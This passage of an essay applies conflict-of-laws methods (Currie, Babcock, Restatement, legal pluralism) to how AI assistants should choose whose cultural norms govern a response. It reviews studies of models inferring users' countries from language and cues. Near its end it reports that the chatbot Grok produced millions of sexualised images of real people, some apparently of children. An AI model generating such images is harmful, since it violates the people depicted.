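In the 1950s and 1960s the American scholar Brainerd Currie developed a more definite method for comparing laws, called *governmental interest analysis*. As Roosevelt describes it, the method treats a law as a tool for carrying out a state's policy, so a state has an interest in a case if applying its law would advance that policy. The court starts with its own law. If one party asks it to apply another state's law, the court looks at the purposes of both laws. When only one state has an interest, the case is a "false conflict" and the court applies that state's law. On this account, applying foreign law is justified because it serves the foreign state's policy without undermining the policy of the court's own state.

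*Babcock v. Jackson*, which New York's highest court decided in 1963, is the best-known example of this kind of reasoning. Banu recounts that Ms Babcock was a guest in Mr Jackson's car when he crashed in Ontario during a weekend trip. Both lived in Rochester, New York. An Ontario statute prevented guests from suing their drivers, and New York had no such statute. The old rule applied the law of the place of injury, which would have defeated her claim. The court observed that the statute was meant to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to defraud insurers. Ontario had no reason to protect a New York driver's insurer from a New York passenger, so the court applied New York law.

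Currie's method is less helpful when both states have an interest, which he called a "true conflict". He thought courts had no proper way to rank two states' interests, so he told them to apply their own state's law. He recommended the same when neither state had an interest. Roosevelt considers this preference for the court's own law discriminatory, although he notes that Currie regarded it as a stopgap. The preference also makes the result depend on where the claimant sues. In addition, the purpose of a law is often uncertain, and Roosevelt reports the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's criticism that Currie derived his "interests" from his own theory and not from ordinary interpretation of what legislatures had enacted.

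The Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws (1971) combined several of these approaches. In tort cases, courts following it apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the issue. They consider contacts such as where the injury and the conduct occurred and where the parties live, along with the policies of the states involved, the parties' justified expectations and the need for predictable results. Roosevelt complains that the Restatement lists a "dizzying number of factors" without indicating their relative weight, but he grants that it at least identifies relevant considerations. Willis Reese, who led the drafting, later defended an eclectic approach, but in *A Suggested Approach to Choice-of-Law* (1989) he also urged courts to develop rules instead of deciding each case ad hoc.

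Other courts have kept the older rules. In *Tolofson v. Jensen* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the law of the place of injury should apply even if both parties come from somewhere else. The court reasoned, in a line Banu quotes, that "between order and fairness, order comes first".

Banu argues that the two traditions are more compatible than their supporters think and often lead to the same decisions. Rome II supports this, because when both parties habitually live in the same country, it applies that country's law instead of the law of the place of the damage. If New York and Ontario were separate countries under that regulation, this exception would apply New York law and allow Ms Babcock compensation, and the court would not have to ask why Ontario passed its statute. But Cavers's objection applies to this rule too. If New York had passed the statute instead of Ontario,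 the same exception would have prevented her from suing.

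## Applying choice-of-law methods to cultural norms

Courts developed choice-of-law methods for legal systems, which have officials, procedures for settling doubtful points and, usually, a territory where their rules apply. A community's norms may have none of these. A judge can establish that a crash happened in Ontario and that Ontario had a particular statute, but no similar border separates the people who expect a catalogue to omit a dead painter's name from those who don't.

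Knop and colleagues nevertheless assume that the method can apply, at least in theory, wherever the norms of different communities overlap. They were writing for feminist legal scholars, who had long disagreed about practices such as veiling and polygamy. Some, like the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, held that women's equality should override a culture's claims. Critics replied that liberalism is a culture too, and that the members of any culture argue about what it requires. Knop and colleagues thought this debate had become stuck on the question of how much difference to accept. A court using this method reaches that question last, after several technical steps, when it may have become easier or disappeared.

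### A father, a daughter and a company's shares

The example is a hypothetical version of a real California lawsuit that the parties settled. Toru, who lives in Japan, founded a health-food company there. His daughter Yoshiko is a Japanese citizen living in California. He signed a document giving her all the shares in the company's Californian subsidiary, and both the English and the Japanese versions called the transfer a gift. A year later he had her sign a proxy that let him vote the shares for eleven months. After it expired, he went on making the important decisions for several years.

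Then the subsidiary lost a customer that had provided 75% of its business. Yoshiko sold unused land to raise cash, while Toru wanted a merger with an associate's company. He now asks a Californian court to declare that he still owns the subsidiary in substance. He says he transferred the shares "in name only", to prepare for succession after his death. Yoshiko says he gave her full control.

Under California law, a valid gift of shares carries the right to control them, so Toru seems to have made a mistake. But in Japan, heads of family companies often transfer shares in name only, and courts there have held that the nominal owner does not gain control. The practice fits a traditional view of the household as a business that lasts for generations under one head.

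A judge who began with Californian company law would probably treat Japanese practice as an afterthought. Once the judge notices the *foreign element* (both parties are Japanese citizens, and Toru signed the papers in Japan), Toru's conduct looks like an ordinary way of planning a succession. In common-law courts the parties must raise foreign law themselves. Yoshiko and Toru can therefore decide, issue by issue, whether to rely on Japanese rules, and the court does not assume that Yoshiko's culture determines what she wants.

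Because *jurisdiction* is separate from *choice of law*, a Californian court can keep the whole case and still apply Japanese rules. Knop and colleagues contrast this with a proposal by the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar, who would divide authority between a state and its minority communities, with each deciding certain issues by its own rules. Likewise, a US company controls what its assistant writes for the catalogue, but that does not commit it to applying US norms to the painter.

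*Characterisation* shows what is at stake in the dispute. If the dispute is about a company, a superior's interference matters little legally, but the court will hold Toru to the words of his document. If it is about a family, a father's control over his adult daughter looks more like oppression, but it is also more plausible that the documents leave out part of what the two understood. The judge has to choose a category while recognising that a Japanese court could reasonably choose another.

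With *issue-splitting*, the court could use Japanese law to decide whether Toru could transfer the shares and keep control, and California law to decide whether he may contradict a written document with evidence of his private intent. Neither decision requires a view on whether family gifts generally exploit women. Here, father and daughter even agree that the gift was meant to strengthen her position, since Toru feared she would lose out to her brother.

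The court can also ask whether the two laws actually conflict in this case. California law requires a giver to hand over a gift completely, and Toru argues that he never did. Yoshiko relies on Japanese law, which has no such requirement. Knop and colleagues suggest that the Californian rule protects givers and the Japanese rule protects recipients. Since the giver lives in Japan and the recipient in California, neither state has much interest in applying its own rule, so the laws do not seem to conflict here.

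They admit that this involves "something of a sleight of hand", because nobody can refute such claims about what a law is for. The court also still has to decide whether the gift was valid. Currie's default for such cases is the court's own law, which is the law Toru wants on this issue. Showing that two communities have little at stake does not decide the case without a default rule.

German courts can also soften a conflict through a doctrine called *acting under the wrong law*. It lets a court take account of the law that people had in mind when they arranged their affairs, even though a different law applies. Toru may have arranged a Californian gift by Japanese habits without noticing. Knop and colleagues think this describes many people who move between countries better than the idea that they deliberately mix cultures. The curator in Singapore may likewise be following British practice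 without having chosen it.

If the court uses the public policy exception to refuse to apply the Japanese rule, it says only that the rule violates California's basic values. It does not have to claim that the rule is objectively wrong or that Japan should change it.

### Tools for thinking

Knop and colleagues never say who should get the shares. They describe the steps as "first and foremost tools with which to think" because of the limits on what a judge can know. Three experts on Japanese law would probably give three accounts of name-only transfers, since Japan has competing norms and interests and no single "Japanese culture" for the court to discover. The judge must still make a definite finding about what Japanese law is.

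They compare this to geometry, where mathematicians learn a great deal by reasoning about lines with no thickness, although no such line exists. A judge can similarly treat the dispute *as if* it were about company law, and Japanese law *as if* it had one settled content, to decide a narrow question, but there is a danger of forgetting that these are fictions.

One objection is that technical steps hide political choices. Conflict of laws has arguably helped to uphold slavery and to give effect to Nazi laws while appearing neutral. Another objection is that the steps are so flexible that a judge can reach any result. Knop and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that specialists know these criticisms well because their textbooks teach them together with the rules. They also cite a study by Christopher Whytock that found choice-of-law decisions somewhat predictable in practice.

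The answer defends the scholars better than it defends the method, because a judge who knows that a category is flexible can still use it to favour one side. The example shows that the steps uncover questions that "respect Japanese culture" would miss, such as whether the dispute is about a family or a company. Because the case has no verdict, it does not show that the steps would lead two judges to the same answer. On this evidence, an AI developer could reasonably use the steps as a checklist, but would need more evidence before using them as a decision procedure.

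### Communities that are not states

In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007), the American legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman gives a fuller argument for extending conflict of laws beyond states. He argues that clashes between overlapping systems of norms are unavoidable and sometimes desirable as a source of alternative ideas. He wants decision-makers to defer to other communities' norms where they can, and to explain why when they cannot.

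Sedler (2005), in *Law Beyond Borders*, summarises an earlier article by Berman on choice of law. Berman argued that if people form communities through shared identification and not only by living near each other, there is no intrinsic reason to privilege the nation-state. Towns, schools and religions are communities within states, and some communities of interest cross borders. In his view, a court should therefore consider which communities the parties are affiliated with and how strongly, instead of counting their contacts with a territory.

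A dispute over the web address barcelona.com shows the difference. A Spanish citizen had registered the address through a registrar in Virginia, and Barcelona's city council claimed it under Spanish trademark law. A US appeals court applied US law because the registrar was American. Berman thought a court that considered affiliation should have decided the case differently. By the same reasoning, the location of an AI developer's offices would be a weak reason to apply US norms to a note about an Aboriginal painter.

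Online publication also makes some conflicts harder to avoid. Berman's *Towards a cosmopolitan vision of conflict of laws* gives the example of two shops, one in New York and one in Australia. Both can be called "Berman's" because their customers are unlikely to confuse them, but only one can own a particular domain name. The curator's single online note raises the same difficulty.

Berman said he was not trying to provide systematic answers to specific cases, and the notion of affiliation does not settle, for example, how a court should compare a weak tie to one community with a strong tie to another. Opinio Juris' *Berman Book Discussion* (2012), on his later book, raises the related problem of which non-state communities deserve recognition and who counts as a member.

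The German legal scholar Ralf Michaels, one of Knop's co-authors, objected that states still run conflict of laws. Sedler reports Michaels's finding that states almost never treat community norms as law, but use them in other ways. The common law absorbed parts of merchant custom, courts consult commercial practice when they interpret contracts, and states leave some matters to industry codes. According to Michaels, a state that recognised non-state norms as law would weaken its own position. Contracts are a limited exception. *Michaels on Non State Law in the Hague Principles* explains that an international set of principles lets the parties choose non-state law even when a state court hears the dispute.

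This objection has less force for AI. A company that lets its assistant follow a community's mourning custom gives up no monopoly on making law, and nobody has to decide whether the custom is "law". The company needs a way to handle overlapping norms without a higher authority that every community accepts. Michaels, in *Global Legal Pluralism and Conflict of Laws*, later argued that conflict of laws does this well. Dialogue between communities may fail, or the stronger side may impose its view, and a higher law can settle a dispute only if both sides accept it as higher. Conflict of laws needs neither dialogue nor a higher law, because each system has its own rules about when to give way to another. The drawback is that these rules belong to the forum, so a choice rule written by a US developer would be that developer's rule.

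### Choosing between communities in one territory

Some states have had to choose between the norms of people who live side by side, where territory is little help as a connecting factor. In India, for example, the marriage law that applies depends on the spouses' religious community.

The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had a body of law for cases between population groups. From the 1920s, Article 163 of the colony's basic law divided people into Europeans, Natives and Foreign Orientals. Membership depended mainly on descent, although Japanese people also counted as Europeans. The child of an unmarried European father and a native mother counted as European if the father legally recognised the child. Under a regulation of 1898, a woman who married into another group took her husband's legal status. Land kept its own status regardless of who held it, so customary law could govern a plot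 whose holder was not a Native.

South Africa still has a statutory rule for choosing between customary laws, in section 1 of the Law of Evidence Amendment Act 45 of 1988. It applies to disputes between Black litigants who belong to different "tribes", the Act's own word:

1. If the parties have agreed on a system of indigenous law, the court may apply it.
2. Without an agreement, the court may apply only the system in operation where the defendant lives, works or does business.
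3. If several systems operate there, and the place is outside a tribal area, the court may apply only the law of the defendant's own tribe.

The Act also excludes indigenous law that conflicts with public policy or natural justice, but protects the custom of bridewealth from this exclusion. Section 1 contains no test for deciding which tribe a person belongs to.

These rules show that it is possible in practice to choose between communities using familiar connecting factors, such as agreement, residence and membership. The rules would not transfer neatly to the catalogue. If the painter's family complained about the note, the curator would be in the defendant's position, and a rule modelled on South Africa's would favour her norms over theirs. That preference makes sense in a lawsuit, where someone is trying to make the defendant pay or give something up, but it is harder to justify when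 it favours the person about to publish.

Critics have made two main complaints about rules of this kind. The first is that they assign people fixed identities. A Dutch official could place a family in a category that had little to do with how its members lived, and a woman could lose her own community's law by marrying. Knop and colleagues describe a comparable Canadian rule, under which Sandra Lovelace lost her legal status as a Maliseet Indian when she married a non-Indian man. An Indian man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept his status. The anthropologist James Weiner adds that the differences states claim to tolerate are often products of the states' own laws and procedures.

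The second complaint is that such rules freeze custom. Once a court has written down a community's custom, later courts may apply that record after the custom has changed. South Africa's Constitutional Court addressed this problem in *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004). It distinguished the customary law found in statutes, textbooks and old judgments from the living custom that people follow, and struck down the official rule that preferred male heirs.

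The legal scholar John Griffiths criticized such arrangements more generally as "weak legal pluralism", because state law remains the highest authority and decides how far each custom applies. According to Michaels, Griffiths was thinking mainly of colonial and postcolonial states. The criticism also fits a company that classifies the world's communities and decides when each one's norms count.

An AI assistant could easily repeat both mistakes. It might guess someone's community from a surname or a postcode, or apply a mourning custom from an old ethnography to a family that no longer observes it. The Australian practice of asking the family avoids much of this, because the relatives say which custom they follow and what it now requires.

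### What a court has that an assistant lacks

None of the alignment proposals described so far takes its choice rules from conflict of laws. Leibo and colleagues' polycentric governance comes closest, but it would still need rules for a text that falls under more than one authority. Applying choice-of-law methods to AI responses therefore extends them by analogy, and the analogy is weak in several places.

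| A court usually has | An AI assistant usually has |
|---|---|
| Parties who argue for each side | A user, with nobody to speak for the subject or the readers |
| Evidence that the other side can challenge | The user's account and whatever its training or a search provides |
| A published text of the rule | Norms that may be unwritten and may vary between families |
| A higher court that can correct mistakes | No routine appeal for the people affected |
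| One dispute at a time | Many similar requests, answered under the same standing rules |

The lack of a settled text is probably the least serious of these. Courts have this problem too, because a written rule can be a poor guide to actual practice. A judge who read only Japan's company statute would find no difference from California law on control of shares, and would miss name-only ownership. The lack of appeals matters more. A developer could partly make up for it by letting families complain and have a text corrected, though a correction would not help relatives who had already seen the name.

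The absence of the other parties is a much larger gap and the main reason the evidence is poor. In the share dispute, Yoshiko can challenge her father's account of Japanese custom. But the painter's family do not know the curator has asked for a note, so they cannot tell the assistant that her information is wrong or that they have already given permission. If an assistant applied foreign norms only when someone raised them, as common-law courts do with foreign law, it would nearly always apply the user's or developer's norms. To apply the family's norms, it would have to raise them itself.

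The number of cases a mistake affects matters as much. When a court misunderstands foreign law, the damage is limited, because its finding does not bind later courts. Knop and colleagues regard this as one way the law acknowledges how hard it is to understand another culture. An assistant that wrongly treats a community's mourning custom as abandoned may repeat the mistake in every note about that community's dead, and each family will see only its own case. In this respect, a developer who writes a choice rule for an assistant is closer to a legislator than to a judge, but lacks the evidence from earlier disputes that a legislator could draw on.

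The assistant has one advantage over a court. Toru and Yoshiko had already fallen out when he sued, so the judge could only decide between them. The curator has not yet published the note, so the assistant can ask whether she has contacted the family, and she can still do so before any relative reads it.

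## The user's background and the place of deployment

The simplest choice rules use facts about the request. One is the *user's background*, meaning the community whose norms the user grew up with or now lives by. Another is the place of deployment, which is Singapore in the catalogue case. Both resemble connecting factors that courts use, such as a person's habitual residence or the place of an act.

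### The case for each factor

The best reason for relying on the user's background is that she asked for the response, will decide what to do with it, and often is the only person who will live with the result. If she asks what to cook during a religious fast, she has already decided to keep the fast, and an assistant that ignored the rules of the fast would override her decision.

Users also expect an answer they can understand without translating it into their own terms. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses the idea of a "pragmatic speaker", who chooses words to suit a particular listener. A user from the US who asks about an oven temperature will usually want it in Fahrenheit, while a user from France will want Celsius.

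Following the norms of the place of deployment makes an assistant's responses more predictable. The company knows in advance where it offers the assistant, so it can apply one standard to everyone there without finding out who each user is, and users can learn what to expect.

Local institutions are another reason to give weight to the place of deployment. Tax offices, courts and schools apply their rules to residents whatever their background, so a Brazilian and a Norwegian who rent flats in the same city need to know the same tenancy law. This reason is weaker for informal norms, such as how people in Singapore should write about a dead painter, because no official sets them.

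Both factors need a more exact definition before an assistant could use them. The curator's upbringing connects her to Britain and her residence to Singapore, and she might identify with either, both or neither. The place of deployment can also be ambiguous. If she writes to the assistant during a week in Sydney, the company still offers her the service in Singapore but delivers the response in Australia. A rule based on delivery would then select Australian norms, although the painter, the catalogue and its readers are the same. Beale's rule had a similar defect in the case of the poisoned train passenger.

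### What both factors leave out

Neither factor takes account of the people the response is about or of anyone else who reads it.

In the catalogue case, a rule based on the curator's upbringing selects British norms, so the assistant prints the painter's name. A rule based on the place of deployment selects Singapore's norms, but if Singapore has no settled norm on printing the name, the assistant needs another rule. The painter's family has no influence on the outcome under either rule.

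The user's background and the place of deployment don't account for differences in subject or audience. In the school newsletter, both factors lead to British norms whether the paragraph is about the caretaker or the Aboriginal painter, because the teacher and the place of deployment are the same in both versions. They would also lead to the same norms for a note in the curator's private diary as for her public catalogue.

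Someone who favours the norms of the user's background could reply that the assistant is a writing tool and the curator is responsible for what she publishes. She also knows more about the catalogue than the assistant does and can telephone the family, so there is good reason to leave many decisions to her. But her autonomy doesn't extend to giving permission on the family's behalf, and if she has never heard of the mourning custom, she isn't making a choice about it.

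The argument from expectations has a similar limit. It supports writing for whoever will read the response, and the catalogue's readers are mostly people other than the curator.

The user's background and the place of deployment are suitable guides to which norms apply when a response mainly affects the user or concerns her dealings with local institutions. Examples include advice about a fast, a tenancy or an oven. Even then, the assistant has to find out what her background is or where she is.

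### Migrants and travellers

Users seldom say where they come from. The assistant usually has only the language of the request, some hints in the conversation and perhaps a location that the company supplies. These clues all point to the same place for someone who has always lived in one country and writes in its main language, but they often conflict for migrants and travellers.

| User and question | Language | Location | Upbringing | What the answer depends on |
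|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse from Shanghai who works in Berlin asks about unemployment insurance | Chinese | Germany | China | German rules |
| A student from India who lives in Canada asks, on holiday in Tokyo, when her tax return is due | English | Japan | India | Canadian rules |
| A Mexican-born man in Chicago asks what to write to his bereaved aunt in Oaxaca | Spanish | United States | Mexico | Probably the customs of his aunt's family |

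An assistant that relied on location would be right only about the nurse, and one that relied on upbringing would be roughly right, but only about the man in Chicago. Neither would give the right country for the student's tax question, and English is spoken in too many countries for the language to identify it.

Even when a user's language matches their background, the language rarely identifies one community. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a medical question in Spanish might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Researchers still use language as a stand-in for culture because every request is written in some language, while someone has to supply any other context.

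Some research projects forbid inferring location or cultural identity from language alone. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) instructs its annotators not to assign a location to a prompt solely because it isn't in English, so the location of "Hola, cómo estás?" is marked unknown. In one of its prompts, *NORMCRAFT* instructs the model not to infer cultural identities from names or language.

A person's background also may not correspond to a single country. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied how models describe communities in mainland Southeast Asia that share a history, language and culture across state borders. Models tended to reduce these identities to a single national one. They often did so in open-ended accounts even when they had correctly answered a direct factual question about the community, so giving them more facts might not solve the problem.

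### What models assume from language

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whether models treat the language of a request as a sign of which country's rules apply. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese developers.

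Each model answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator fluent in both languages read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's framework each used.

Without an added instruction, the models often avoided choosing a country. The US-developed models used a US framework for 29.2% of the prompts in English, and most of their other responses compared countries or stayed general. Prompts in Chinese had a stronger effect, with the same models using a Chinese framework for 42.9% of them and the Chinese-developed models for 61.7%.

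When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used a US framework. For Chinese prompts, 53.3% used a Chinese framework, and most of the rest stayed general despite the instruction. The language effect had the same direction in all seven models. A model's country of origin mattered much less, since even US-developed models used a US framework in fewer than 1% of their Chinese responses.

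The nurse in Berlin could therefore receive a fluent explanation of Chinese unemployment insurance. She might not notice the mistake, because newcomers to a country are often the least able to tell that an answer describes the wrong system.

However, the percentages do not measure how often this happens to real users. The prompts were bare phrases, whereas a real user might mention a city or answer a follow-up question. The study also could not separate the effect of language from other possible causes, such as small translation differences or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models. The annotation seems fairly reliable, since a second annotator who checked 150 responses agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

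*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages. Its dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" Annotators collected the correct answers for 49 locales, each combining a language with a place where people speak it.

For each language other than English, the researchers measured bias towards the United States by comparing how often a model's responses included the US answer with how often that answer was also correct locally, since two countries may, for example, have the same drinking age. Averaged over the models, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses but matched only 26% of the correct local answers, giving an average US bias of 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

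In the most common form of this bias, found in 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the US one. In 8.7%, several local answers were possible and the model chose one that matched the US. A US answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%, as when a model answered a question in French about "the constitution" with the date of the US Constitution.

These results seem to conflict with Wang and Suresh's finding that models hardly ever used a US framework for Chinese prompts. The results probably differ partly because the two studies counted responses differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted a response that listed both the Chinese and the US answers as including the US answer, while Wang and Suresh would have recorded it as covering several countries. LocQA's figure is also an average over 11 languages.

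LocQA also shows which countries models favour when several share a language. For each country, the researchers divided its share of the models' answers by its share of the correct answers in the dataset. A score above 1 means models over-represent the country. In Spanish, models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

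On average, a country with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher, and the logarithm of population accounted for about 41% of the variation in scores between countries. If an assistant must guess, favouring large countries makes sense because more users will get the right answer. But the mistakes will consistently fall on users from smaller countries. A Honduran who writes in Spanish will get the wrong answer much more often than a Mexican.

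*Instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests, made models list more possible answers. This reduced the imbalance between countries that share a language, but the additional answer was often the US one, so the US bias grew.

LocQA covers facts such as laws, dates and voltages, not norms. A language model did most of the scoring, but it agreed with human reviewers on 92% of 80 sampled judgments.

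There is less evidence about cultural advice, but it suggests a similar effect. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, without including any cultural information. They put the requests to five models in six languages and translated the responses into English. They then used another model to classify the culture each response reflected, and in most cases the result was a culture associated with the original language.

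The advice also varied in quality, with answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scoring lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Someone who writes in Swahili may therefore get worse advice that also assumes an African setting. But a single model gave all the scores, and the five models tested were small or medium-sized.

A user's language affects different models in different ways. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the effects of a user's language and a stated country on three models. All three responded strongly to the stated country. When users wrote in their native language, Claude's answers became more collectivist, giving more weight to the group, while Gemini's became more individualist. GPT-5.4 was insensitive to language. The effect may partly reflect style, because formal Hindi can sound more deferential than casual English. Still,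 a developer who relied on language to convey a user's norms could get opposite results from two models.

### Cues in the conversation

Users also reveal their background through details such as a phone number or the name of a shop. Miao and colleagues tested whether models detect these cues and use them. Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 English conversations set in ten countries. In each one, the user chats with an assistant and then asks about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer shows. Most of the questions involve units of measurement, because these are standard within a country and so allowed the researchers to mark answers right or wrong.

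When the researchers asked which country the user came from, the models were right about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. Their choice of units when answering the user's question improved much more slowly. The models often failed to use what they could infer, even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

The gap narrowed when the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering. The best models then chose the right unit about as often as they identified the right country, or more often, while smaller models still had a noticeable gap. This suggests that many of the failures happen because the models have both pieces of knowledge but don't connect them.

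People sometimes get this task wrong. The researchers asked people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five years to play the assistant. These participants chose the expected unit in 91.2% of conversations with users from that country, but in only 75% of control conversations with US users.

Models also made inconsistent assumptions when there were no cues. Most responses declined to name the user's country, and those that guessed usually chose the United States. Yet the models gave prices in dollars while mostly using metric units, which people in the US do not normally use. An assistant's defaults can therefore be a mixture that matches no country.

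The models' inference is near-perfect after two cues, but both cues in a CAPRI conversation point to the same country. The dataset has no user with, for example, a Chinese name and a French phone number. The models might be much less accurate for migrants, whose cues can point to different countries. Miao and colleagues treat each country as one culture and warn that personalising by culture can ignore people with two cultures and perpetuate stereotypes.

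They also translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. The one model they tested then inferred the user's country easily but still sometimes answered in US dollars. The translated users came from South Korea, France and Brazil, so guessing the country from the language always gave the correct answer. That guess would sometimes be wrong for real users, since French is an official language in 29 countries.

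Other research suggests that the effects of combined cues are hard to predict. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations containing demographic cues with matching conversations without them. In five models, the cues changed the recommendations even though the user never stated an identity. The size of the change closely followed a signal inside the model, with correlations of up to 0.87. When several cues appeared together, the internal signals largely combined, but their effects on the recommendations did not simply add up. Testing a British name and a Singaporean phone number separately would therefore not tell a developer how a model will treat someone who has both.

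*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signs of a user's race or gender, and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions about how models treat the groups. Results from a test that uses names may therefore be weak evidence of how a model responds to dialect.

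### Stating the country

Telling a model the relevant country usually helps. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models understand emotional reactions in different countries, compared prompts in the local language with and without the country's name. Adding the name raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21% in Hindi but by only 1% in Spanish. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with an international survey of values. Most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture. Naming a culture moved seven of the eight closer to that culture, though they had trouble matching Japan and China.

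The stated country is only one influence on a model's answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models' survey answers resembled those of US participants more than those of Chinese participants. This difference was smaller when the researchers told a model that it was from China, wrote to it in Chinese, or used a model made by a Chinese company. In LocQA, models still made some errors after the researchers named the country. The more accurate models made fewer of these errors, but a larger share of the ones they made were US answers.

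Companies can supply the country automatically by adding the user's location to the model's instructions, but this can affect responses that have nothing to do with location. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this *location leakage*. They gave five models requests that do not depend on where the user is, along with a location in one of 193 countries. They placed the location in a short user profile before the request, in the model's general instructions (its *system prompt*), or in both. They counted a response as leakage if it explicitly mentioned the user's country or something derived from it.

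In one example, a user whose profile gave their location as Kiribati asked for a metaphor involving time, and the model answered that time is "a tide in Kiribati". On a set of 100 open-ended requests, the rate of such leakage for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.04% without a location to 31.7% with the location in both the user profile and the system prompt. The rate can also depend heavily on how a company supplies the location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 16.0% of responses when it was in a profile but in only 3.8% when it was in the system prompt.

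The profile had an effect even when it contained no location. When Col and Chan replaced the country with the word "Unknown", Llama's rate was still between 0.48% and 2.86%, depending on where they put the word. Some responses treated it as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown".

A local reference is not always a mistake, and some users would like one. The instruction to "avoid being generic" in the system prompt may also have encouraged such references, although leakage was common with the profile alone. But the researchers counted only explicit references, so they would have missed changes in tone or assumptions in responses that didn't name a place.

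This kind of change would matter more for the catalogue. If the assistant mentioned Singapore in a note about an Australian painter, the curator could delete the reference. She would find it much harder to notice that her location had affected which facts the assistant treated as sensitive. Col and Chan add that a company may collect location data for another purpose, such as routing requests, and the model may then use it to shape content without the user's knowledge or consent.

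### Asking, stating the assumption or inferring silently

An assistant that lacks a fact about the user can ask for it, state what it is assuming, or guess without saying so.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main cost | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user supplies the fact | It takes time, and the user may not understand why it matters | A mistake would be costly, as with tax or employment rights |
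| Stating the assumption | The user gets an answer at once and can correct it | The user has to notice the statement and know that it is wrong | There is a likely answer and a mistake is easy to repair |
| Inferring silently | The user has to do nothing | Mistakes stay hidden, and guesses may follow stereotypes | A mistake is harmless and obvious, as with units or spelling |

Wang and Suresh recommend that the assistant ask which country is relevant when the answer depends heavily on a country's rules and the user has not named one. If the assistant answers before it knows, they suggest that it briefly compare several countries or state at the start which country it has assumed. They acknowledge that frequent questions are tiresome and may burden newcomers who do not yet know the local terms. Long comparisons are also harder to read. They did not test these designs on users, so it is uncertain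 how many people would notice a stated assumption and correct it.

A question to the user should ask for the fact that the choice rule depends on. The student in Tokyo can answer "In which country are you resident for tax?" more usefully than "What is your culture?" Questions about identity are harder because a person may have several answers. In the questionnaire in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants choose the culture they identify with most and, separately, the one their family identifies with most, which at least allows the two to differ. But most of the options are national cultures, so someone from a community that spans a border would have to pick one country or choose "Other".

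Users can also give false answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* points out that someone can change a model's behaviour by claiming an identity. This does little harm when a user wants advice about her own life. It is more serious if her background determines how the assistant writes about other people, because she could avoid a norm she dislikes by claiming to come from somewhere else.

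Silent inference has the opposite problem, since the user may be unable to stop it. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographic cues was often less effective than removing the corresponding signal inside the model, which ordinary users don't have the access to do. It was also often hard to remove one cue's influence without affecting the others.

Even if the curator told the assistant exactly where she comes from, it still would not know whether the painter's community avoids the names of the recently dead. The assistant could also state above its draft of the catalogue note that it has followed British practice. The curator could then object, but the painter's relatives would see only the published note.

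## The people the response is about

A choice rule can also use the subject as its connecting factor. The assistant would identify the person or group the response is about and follow their community's norms. In the catalogue case, it would follow the mourning custom if the painter's community observes it.

### The argument for the subject

A text about someone can damage their reputation, reveal something private or cause grief, and the user who asked for it usually suffers none of this harm. The subject took no part in the exchange, so they could not refuse or supply missing facts. Subjects often learn about a text only after others have read it, if at all, and a correction may never reach those readers. Someone should therefore consider the subject's point of view while the assistant is writing. The norms of the subject's community are often the best available evidence of what the subject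 would object to.

This argument supports protecting the subject's interests more directly than it supports following the community's norms, and the two can conflict. If a man has left a strict religious community, a profile that follows its norms might omit his reasons for leaving, which may be what he most wants people to know. Harm to the subject also doesn't always justify silence. An accurate report of bribery harms the minister who took the bribe, but the public has a strong interest in reading it. The argument is strongest when the subject has a lot to lose and following the subject's norms would deprive readers of little.

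### Grok and the people in the pictures

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to edit pictures posted there using Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Many users had Grok undress real people in these pictures. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites an estimate by a non-profit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children.

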